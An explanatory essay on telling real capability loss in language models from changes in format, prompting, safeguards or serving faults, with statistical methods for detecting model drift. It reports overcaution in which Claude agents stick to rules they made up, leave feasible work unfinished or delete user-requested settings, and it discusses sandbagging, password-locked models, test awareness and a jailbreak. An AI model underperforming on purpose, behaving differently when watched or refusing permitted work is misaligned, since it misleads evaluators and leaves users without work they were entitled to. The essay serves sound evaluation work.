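Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model can get a perfect score on such a test by always answering yes. They gave the snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. March GPT-4 called almost all of these prime as well, while June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their habitual guess had changed.

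For the final version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. To see how much the mix of numbers matters, let *q* be the share of primes in the test, *h* the model's accuracy on primes and *c* its accuracy on composites. Overall accuracy is then

*A* = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

Half the numbers were prime, so GPT-4's March accuracy of 84.0% overall and 97.6% on primes implies 70.4% on composites. The same calculation for June gives 2.4% on primes and 99.8% on composites. These rates can be used to calculate how accurate GPT-4 would have been on other mixes of primes and composites.

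| Test set | March | June | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| Half primes, half composites (final version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Numbers drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000, of which 11% are prime (calculated) | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 |
| Half primes, half composites with no factor below 30 (estimated from Narayanan and Kapoor's description) | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |

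The June snapshot would have looked better at mathematics on random numbers, but only because it nearly always answered "composite". It scores higher whenever fewer than about 24% of the numbers are prime. On a set that is half primes and half composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so June's 51.1% shows almost no ability to tell primes from composites under this prompt.

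Both half-and-half sets are balanced, but they give different results for March GPT-4 because their composites differ. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to exclude shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites in this range have such a factor, so their set covers only the hardest 5% or so. Most likely, March GPT-4 often detected small factors and guessed "prime" when it found none. "Equally bad" is therefore fair for the hard composites but too strong for ordinary ones, on which March GPT-4 scored 70% and a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 0%.

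The June snapshot may have lost this skill or only stopped using it. Its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, because it did not follow the request to think step by step. That request had raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but by only 0.1 in June. The pattern is clearer in a second mathematical test, where Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given interval. Answering takes a long series of simple sums. With the step-by-step request, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the June snapshot no longer writing out its reasoning.

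Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June snapshot skipped the reasoning, but thought this unimportant because the March snapshot had mostly imitated reasoning. Its answer for 19997 listed the possible divisors and then ruled them all out without dividing. Chen and colleagues quote this answer as an example of correct reasoning. They checked eight March answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions right. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between carrying out the check and imitating it is unclear.

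A prompt that got the June snapshot to write out its divisions would have been better evidence than either argument. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised the episode as a change in behaviour and said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. They had reasoned that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, and that the regular fine-tuning afterwards mainly changes its behaviour. Fine-tuning can also teach a new skill, so their reasoning is a sensible starting assumption but cannot settle a particular case. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

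### Correct code in the wrong format

The code test result is easier to explain. Chen and colleagues gave each snapshot 50 easy programming problems, asked for "the code only", and sent the answers unedited to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code, and these marks display the code neatly in a chat window but make it invalid as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the test for checking only whether the answer ran as sent, which meant that helpful formatting lowered the newer model's score.

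In the final version, Chen and colleagues also judged the code after removing everything that was not code.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer as sent | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code alone | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, answer as sent | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code alone | 46% | 48% |

With the formatting removed, GPT-4's apparent loss of 42 points becomes a gain of 18, though that gain is nine problems out of 50 and may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a fault because the prompt asked for code only. The service had got worse for a company whose software runs the answers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that telling frustrated users the ability still exists under a different prompt does little to help them.

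Formatting can also create a false gain. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside an agent that looked up facts in Wikipedia, and exact matches with the correct answer rose from 1.2% with the March snapshot to 37.8% with a later one. In one case, the March snapshot had found the right answer, but the agent could not read it because it was not in the expected form.

Refusals are a third source of misleading scores. Asked directly, the June snapshot of GPT-4 answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21% in March. With a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round refusals), it answered 31%, down from 78%. The June snapshot could therefore answer many questions that it normally refused, and its low response rate measures its propensity to answer rather than its ability.

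### What fine-tuning can recover

In cases like GPT-4's, outsiders have no independent way to know whether an ability is hidden or gone. Greenblatt and colleagues created models in which they knew it was hidden. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without using the password.

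On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good worked solution often restored most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and it often restored abilities hidden behind a different password.

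Examples from a weaker model worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on them, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own full performance, however many examples they added. They point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude to draw out dangerous capabilities.

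The experiments also included reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in finding faults in code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

These results give evaluators a rough rule. If a handful of examples brings out a skill that normally takes extensive training, and the improvement extends to problems unlike the examples, the model probably already had the skill. If thousands of examples are needed, the fine-tuning may have taught it. Failing to bring out a skill is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the examples may have been poor, and nobody can write good examples of a task the model does better than any person.

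The rule may also be too optimistic, because these locks were simple. When given the password, most of the locked models imitated a separate model that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained for the task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, recovery took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study models that a developer had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

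### Deliberate underperformance and test awareness

The password-locked models did badly because researchers had trained them to. Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and performs below its real ability without such training.

A change in test awareness can look like a change in capability even if the model's ability is constant. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of dangerous tasks when it takes them for ordinary work, and 50% when it recognises them as a test. If it recognises 20% of the tasks as tests in January, it scores 66%. If a later version recognises 60% of them, it scores 58%. The evaluator would report a loss of 8 percentage points, although the later version is just as dangerous.

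A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 showed signs of recognising tests and reasoning about graders at significant rates. The model did not always mention this in its written reasoning, so an evaluator who only reads transcripts will miss some cases. Anthropic also looked for such awareness in the model's internal activity. Awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings, which is a reason to doubt that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does when graded.

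Researchers can also suppress the internal pattern associated with test awareness and see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic did this for awareness of graders, Mythos 5 communicated differently in coding tasks. This kind of experiment gives better evidence of a causal link than a transcript does, but suppressing the pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's processing.

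The card also reports a direct observation of possible underperformance. For many of its biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On a small fraction of tasks that could serve harmful purposes, even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also assumed, without a direct comparison, that the helpful-only version, an earlier snapshot, had broadly the same dangerous capabilities as the final model. Both judgements may be right, but they come from the developer, and a before-and-after comparison using these tests would depend on them.

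### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Developers can also suppress an ability on purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same weights: Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, for general release with extra safeguards. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts requests by topic) can pass Fable 5 requests that touch on cybersecurity to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that do not trigger the classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that do.

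Anthropic originally chose a different method for frontier model development. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. The safeguards covered work such as pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards.

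The rest of the passage, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it answered, or apply a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told readers it was appalling to lose access in an "under the table fashion". The most important objection for evaluation came from Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that secret degradation could have hindered the outside firms that test models for safety and performance. Such a firm would have recorded a low score on model-development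 tasks with no sign that the underlying model could do better.

A broad benchmark would probably not have revealed the restriction either. If the restriction affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests from ordinary traffic has about a 74% chance of including no affected requests. But a benchmark of training-pipeline tasks might trigger the restriction on almost every item.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. In Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the company apologises for making "the wrong tradeoff". Engadget also says that the restriction was missing from the documentation and that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model, but the original card contradicts both claims. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks them by default and returns a reason. The restriction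 on Fable 5 remains, but a tester can now separate the affected answers from the rest.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, users accused Claude of secretly sabotaging machine-learning work, and some circulated the original June card as proof. In the best-known comparison, reported by Freedom Bunker (2026), a developer called Astropulse showed that an image model built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the Gemini session had started from Claude's work. If so, the second image model had a head start, and the two results cannot be compared.

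Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper, had Gemini audit his code and published logs of what it found. By his account, Claude's agents had deleted members' skin-tone preferences, although staff had told the agents to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. The logs are evidence of unrequested changes, but they cannot establish a motive. Kozloski had asked Gemini a leading question, whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Claude's own admissions are no better as evidence of motive, because models readily admit to mistakes under pressure, as the founder Drew Breunig points out in Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?*.

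A fair comparison would give both models fresh copies of the same code and the same instructions, run each several times, and have someone judge the results without knowing which model produced them. To show that machine-learning work in particular suffers, the comparison would also need to include equally hard tasks from other fields. None of the claims that Freedom Bunker describes was based on such a comparison.

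Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made up during a long task. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), reports figures from the system card of the later Mythos 5.2 that fit this explanation. In repeated medium- and high-difficulty coding tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On medium-difficulty open research tasks, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. Changes to the instructions and scaffold could reduce the early stops, which suggests that much of the problem was habit.

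The same article complicates the denial by reporting that Anthropic had said that month it had changed the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to hold back certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. Anthropic said the changes should not affect ordinary programming or traditional machine-learning research. A user who finds Fable 5.2 weak at work that helps create new AI systems could therefore be seeing overcaution, a deliberate limit or an ordinary mistake. Arbus said Anthropic had also seen overcaution in models without these changes, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Keeper's records list as co-author of the disputed code. If he is right, the new training limits cannot explain Keeper's case, but no independent test has confirmed his account.

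### Tests that separate the explanations

An evaluator who still has both snapshots and the saved answers can work through several tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | Result and what it suggests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the saved answers again, ignoring format | The gap shrinks: the format changed | The new grader may accept answers that users' software rejects |
| Score each kind of question separately | One kind improves as another declines: the habitual guess changed | The evaluator must think of the right kinds |
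| Try several prompts and worked examples on both snapshots | The gap shrinks: one snapshot was not showing an ability | A better prompt may exist that nobody tried |
| Fine-tune both snapshots on the same few good examples | The gap shrinks quickly, also on other problems: the ability was hidden | Fine-tuning may teach the skill, and many customers cannot do it |
| Switch off the safeguards | The gap shrinks: a safeguard suppressed the ability | Usually only the developer and selected testers can do this |
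| Make the test look like ordinary work | The gap shrinks: the model behaves differently in tests | The model may still recognise the test |

Suppose a coding agent scores 60% in January and 40% in July. Ignoring format when grading raises the scores to 61% and 48%. Better prompts then raise them to 66% and 60%, and adding a few worked examples raises them to 68% and 65%. Format accounts for 7 points of the original 20-point gap, and the better prompts and examples close another 10. This split depends partly on the order of the tests, since a better prompt might also have corrected the format.

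The remaining 3 points may reflect an ability that was lost or one that none of these methods brought out. The true loss could also be larger, if the January snapshot has abilities that the new prompts and examples failed to bring out. The evaluator can report only that the July agent scored 3 points lower under the best methods tried.

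## Detecting that something has changed

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of its tasks in January and 67% in July. Before looking for a cause, the evaluator has to show that the gap is larger than chance would explain.

The usual method starts by assuming that the agent's true success rate is the same on both dates (the null hypothesis). The evaluator then calculates how often an unchanged agent would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that probability (the *p*-value) is below a limit set beforehand, usually 5%, the evaluator reports a change. With a 5% limit, about one in 20 tests of an unchanged agent ends in a false alarm. The test can also miss a real change. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size, and evaluators usually plan for 80%.

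### Standard error and paired tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. If an agent attempts *n* tasks once each and solves a share *s* of them, it is

SE = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points for the January score and 1.49 for July. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.45² + 1.49²), or about 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the loss extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, from −1.1 to 7.1 points. This interval includes zero, so the evaluator cannot report a change.

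But if the agent attempted the same 1,000 tasks on both dates, this calculation throws away information. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some too hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the versions apart. The evaluator should compare the results task by task, as in this invented example:

| | Solved in July | Failed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in January | 620 | 80 |
| Failed in January | 50 | 250 |

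Only 130 tasks changed result. Let *b* be the number that the agent lost (80) and *c* the number it gained (50). The standard error of the difference is now

SE = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²) / *n*)

which gives 1.1 points. The loss is still 3 points, but the interval has shrunk to between 0.8 and 5.2, and the evaluator can report a decline.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use only the 130 changed results. If the agent is no worse, each is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 80 or more losses is about 0.5%. This is an exact, one-sided form of a test Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler and colleagues used it to detect a drop of 0.79 points in a small Llama model after they reduced the numerical precision of some of its calculations. They report that even a drop of 0.3 points can be significant with enough test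 items.

Some results change even when nobody has altered the system and its output should not be random. Computers round numbers, and the rounding error depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. Counting every changed result as damage will therefore raise false alarms, so an evaluator needs to check whether clearly more results got worse than got better. Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change, since they cost money and add no information. On one large benchmark, they could drop almost half the questions and keep most of the useful ones.

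All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If 20 tasks come from the same code repository, an agent that misunderstands the repository may fail all of them. An evaluator who ignores such groups will underestimate the standard error and often mistake random variation for a real change. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a version that allows for the grouping gave 1.34.

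### How many runs a test needs

An agent's score depends partly on chance, both in which tasks were included in the test and in how the agent happened to perform on each of them that day. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. An evaluator can ignore data noise if they care only about these particular tasks, but needs to include both to generalise to other tasks. Pairing, which compares results from before and after the suspected change task by task, can reduce data noise enough for the evaluator to detect differences several times smaller.

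Repeated runs reduce prediction noise. Suppose the evaluator runs each of *n* tasks *K* times on each date. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₀²/*K* + *σ*₁²/*K*) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest change the evaluator wants to detect, *σ*₀² and *σ*₁² are the average run-to-run variances within a task in January and July, and *ω*² measures how much the true change differs from task to task. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many tasks.

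In one of Miller's examples, with *ω*² = 1/9 and no run-to-run variation, the test needs 969 tasks to detect a difference of 3 points. In another, with 198 tasks and a lot of run-to-run variation (*σ*² = 1/6), raising *K* from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller chose these values for two different models, which tend to be good at different tasks, but two versions of one system are often much more alike. If a change lowers the success rate by the same amount on every task, *ω*² is zero, and ten runs on the same 198 tasks can detect a loss of about 3.6 points. Extra runs are therefore especially useful for detecting a slight change in an existing product.

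Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation in the results. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. A model behaves differently at a lower temperature, so the test no longer measures the product that people use. The variation may also just shift to the differences between questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always gets it wrong if it had a 40% chance. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

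### Checking every day

A company that tests its agent every day will eventually get false alarms. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, 30 daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each day's *p*-value has to be below 0.17%. But this makes each test less likely to detect a real change, and the company has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

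*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes continuous monitoring as a search for an alarm time:

*τ* = the first *t* at which *W*ₜ > *b*

*W*ₜ summarises the evidence up to time *t*, and *b* is a threshold set to keep false alarms rare. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

An e-process is one way to build such a monitor, and it works like a series of bets. Suppose the agent's normal success rate is 70%. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 1.7 after each failure and by 0.7 after each success, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 20 units. If the true rate is still 70%, the bet is fair, because 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the success rate falls to 50%, the money typically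 reaches 20 units after about 35 runs. The guarantee depends on the 70% figure being accurate, so an agent that solved only 67% of its tasks in January could set off the alarm without having changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how much it matters to correct for repeated testing. Li monitored the gap between a language model's grades and people's grades for the same answers. When nothing changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated with each new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. When there was a real change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before it. An older method called Page–Hinkley kept false alarms within its limit but caught one real change only 8% of the time.

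Li also tested what happens when quality drops on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop of this kind, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers to an expensive grader. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budgets, even though each had a stricter threshold to allow for the larger number of tests. The data were partly artificial, but pooling generally dilutes a loss on one topic with answers on unaffected topics.

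The grader in such a set-up is often a model that its provider can update without notice. Li therefore has the current grader keep marking a fixed set of answers that people graded before monitoring began. Changes in the product cannot affect these answers, so a shift in their marks suggests that the grader has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs.

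### Comparing outputs instead of scores

A second family of tests checks whether two collections of outputs could have come from the same probability distribution. Unlike the tests so far, these don't require tasks that have a right answer or can be graded.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for customers who use a model through an API and cannot inspect it. The customer sends the same prompts to a reference version and to the current service. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It adds the average count within the reference sample to the average count within the current sample, and subtracts twice the average count between the two. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero. If two reference answers match at 10 positions on average, two current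 answers also match at 10, and one of each matches at only 7, the result is 10 + 10 − 14 = 6, before any scaling.

To find out how large a result chance can produce, evaluators can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the result each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced numerical precision or with a hidden statistical watermark in their text. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test detected fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

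They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, this time with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, and each audit cost less than $1. All the services from Together AI, one of the nine providers, passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

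Failing the test is stronger evidence that two models differ than passing it is that they are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide well-known models. On two benchmarks, one service's "GPT-5" gave answers detectably different from the official model's. According to the paper, however, passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts it used.

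Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities from which the software draws. These numbers contain far more information than the single token that it ends up choosing. The method has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times on each date and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities.
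2. Average the log-probability of each token for each date.
3. Calculate the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the responses between the dates many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by a single step of fine-tuning and others heavily damaged. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that an altered version produces a larger test result than an unaltered one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

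| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the table supports the claim of lower cost better than the claim of higher accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues also designed the benchmark and the winning method. However, the benchmark is a hard test, because many of the altered versions differed from the original far less than a typical product update would.

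Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real services every hour for more than four months. To keep false alarms rare, they reported a change only when the test result rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three involving open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights. The false-alarm rate is unknown because no provider confirmed or denied a change. Two of the companies the team contacted said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

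Some methods for detecting changes in a model use log-probabilities, but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they describe a method that needs only the output text. It finds prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely output, so even a slight change in the model can alter which one appears. They report results on par with the best methods that use log-probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

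### Detecting a change in tendencies

A distribution test can show that a model has changed without showing whether it has become, for example, more willing to help with crimes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures such tendencies. Thirty questions ask whether the model would take more resources or access than its task requires, and another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings. The instrument also includes 35 clearly harmful requests. A separate model labels each reply, and drift is the difference in the percentage of acceptable replies between two versions of the tested model.

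Kaplan first checked how often the method finds a change where there is none. Each of 40 versions answered every prompt twice, and he compared the two sets of answers. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for the questions on resources, 1 of 40 for those on being stopped, and none for the harmful requests. A 5% error rate would produce two false alarms in 40 on average.

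He also calculated the smallest drift that the method would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 to 11 points for the first two sets of questions and 11 to 23 for the harmful requests. Most of the noise came from the tested models. The labelling model gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it labelled a reply again, so more questions would help more than a better labeller.

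Many published studies look for much smaller changes. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a 0.4% rate of harmful answers from a 0.9% rate with 80% power. Thousands of replies to the same eight questions do not meet that requirement because they are not independent.

When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. He fine-tuned one version of the open model Qwen on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and another only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the two versions differed by no more than 3 points in either direction on the questions about resources, based on a 90% confidence interval. With reasoning switched off, the version with harmful training gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. A company that tests only with reasoning on would miss that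 change, and its customers could run into it by choosing a faster setting. Kaplan used small models and induced the drift on purpose, so the size of the effect in commercial products is unknown.

### Why different outputs need not mean different ability

If a system gives every possible output with the same probability as before, on every input, its ability is unchanged. But these probabilities can also change when its ability has not. For example, an instruction to use British spelling would change the wording of many answers but might leave every mathematical result the same.

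In one case Chauvin and colleagues show, a service began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before. They think the provider probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Their monitor still counted this among the 37 suspected changes.

Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems. The two were only moderately related, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (*R*² = 0.392). In one case, two versions of a Llama model produced very different outputs but scored almost the same, because both failed nearly every problem, one by writing faulty code and the other by writing nonsense.

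Measurements of a model's internal activity can mislead in the same way. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on correct medical advice, an internal measure of power-seeking shifted, and harmful advice then shifted it further by about half as much. Yet the model trained on correct advice did not behave worse on the questions about resources.

A company can combine the two kinds of test by running a log-probability check every hour, since it costs so little, and running a paired test on real tasks when the check raises an alarm. But the log-probability check will miss some changes that matter. If a provider makes its model stop sooner to save computing time, the first token may be as likely as before while long answers get worse. A single-token test of the API also doesn't cover the instructions and scaffold of a product built on it.

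### Three overlapping faults in 2025

The serving faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 show how hard detection can be even for the developer. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for longer texts | 5 August | From 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Rare tokens received high probabilities | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
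| Software sometimes left out the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day a routine adjustment sent far more requests to the wrong servers, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two.

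The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. With the third fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether the engineers had debugging tools on.

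Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups of users first, but it gives several reasons why this was not enough. The evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so an answer containing an error could still get full marks. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic's promised remedies include running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. An evaluation on a separate, correctly configured server would have missed the routing error no matter how many tasks it included.

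Even a test on the real servers would have had trouble at first because unaffected requests diluted the damage. Anthropic does not say how much worse the affected answers were, so the following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the normal success rate is 70% and affected requests succeed only 50% of the time. If a share *e* of requests is affected, the average falls by 20 × *e* points. For an unpaired test with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs on each date is approximately

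*n* = 7.85 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / *δ*²

where *δ* is the fall in the average, written as a fraction.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Runs needed on each date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (early August) | 0.16 points | about 1.3 million |
| 16% (worst hour) | 3.2 points | about 3,200 |
| 100% (affected servers only) | 20 points | about 80 |

The affected share was 20 times larger in the second row than in the first, so the number of runs needed is 400 times smaller. Pairing would help, but not enough. Kübler and colleagues consider it typical for 10% of tasks to change result when a developer optimises a model. If that many changed between the two dates, a paired test would still need about 307,000 tasks in early August and about 770 in the worst hour. Testing agents that vary more from run to run would take more tasks.

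The last row shows a better approach, which is to sort test results by type of server. Anthropic could have found the same fault this way with about 80 runs on each type. Li found the same advantage in monitoring each topic separately. An outside tester usually cannot sort results by server, because the service does not disclose which server handled a request.

Sticky routing makes a change even harder for outsiders to detect. If every request in a session goes to the same kind of server, a tester who runs 3,000 tasks in one session during early August has a 99.2% chance of seeing no affected answers. If the session lands on the wrong server, the tester sees a 20-point drop. The 3,000 results are one large group in Miller's sense, and they give no more information about the share of affected users than a single draw. The tester would learn more by opening many separate sessions, preferably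 from different accounts. Users' bitter complaints in August and Anthropic's almost unchanged averages may both have been accurate.

### Three product changes in 2026

In the spring of 2026, people who used Claude Code complained again. This time the model and its servers were working properly, and the causes were the three changes to the product:

| Change | In effect | Models | Result of internal testing |
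|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No problem found before release |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No loss in the first evaluations; a 3% drop on one in a broader set |

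Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a general, erratic decline.

Anthropic had seen in its own tests that lowering the default reasoning effort reduced quality, but it misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed. It told users about the new default and made the setting easier to find, but most left it at medium. After further complaints, Anthropic reversed the change.

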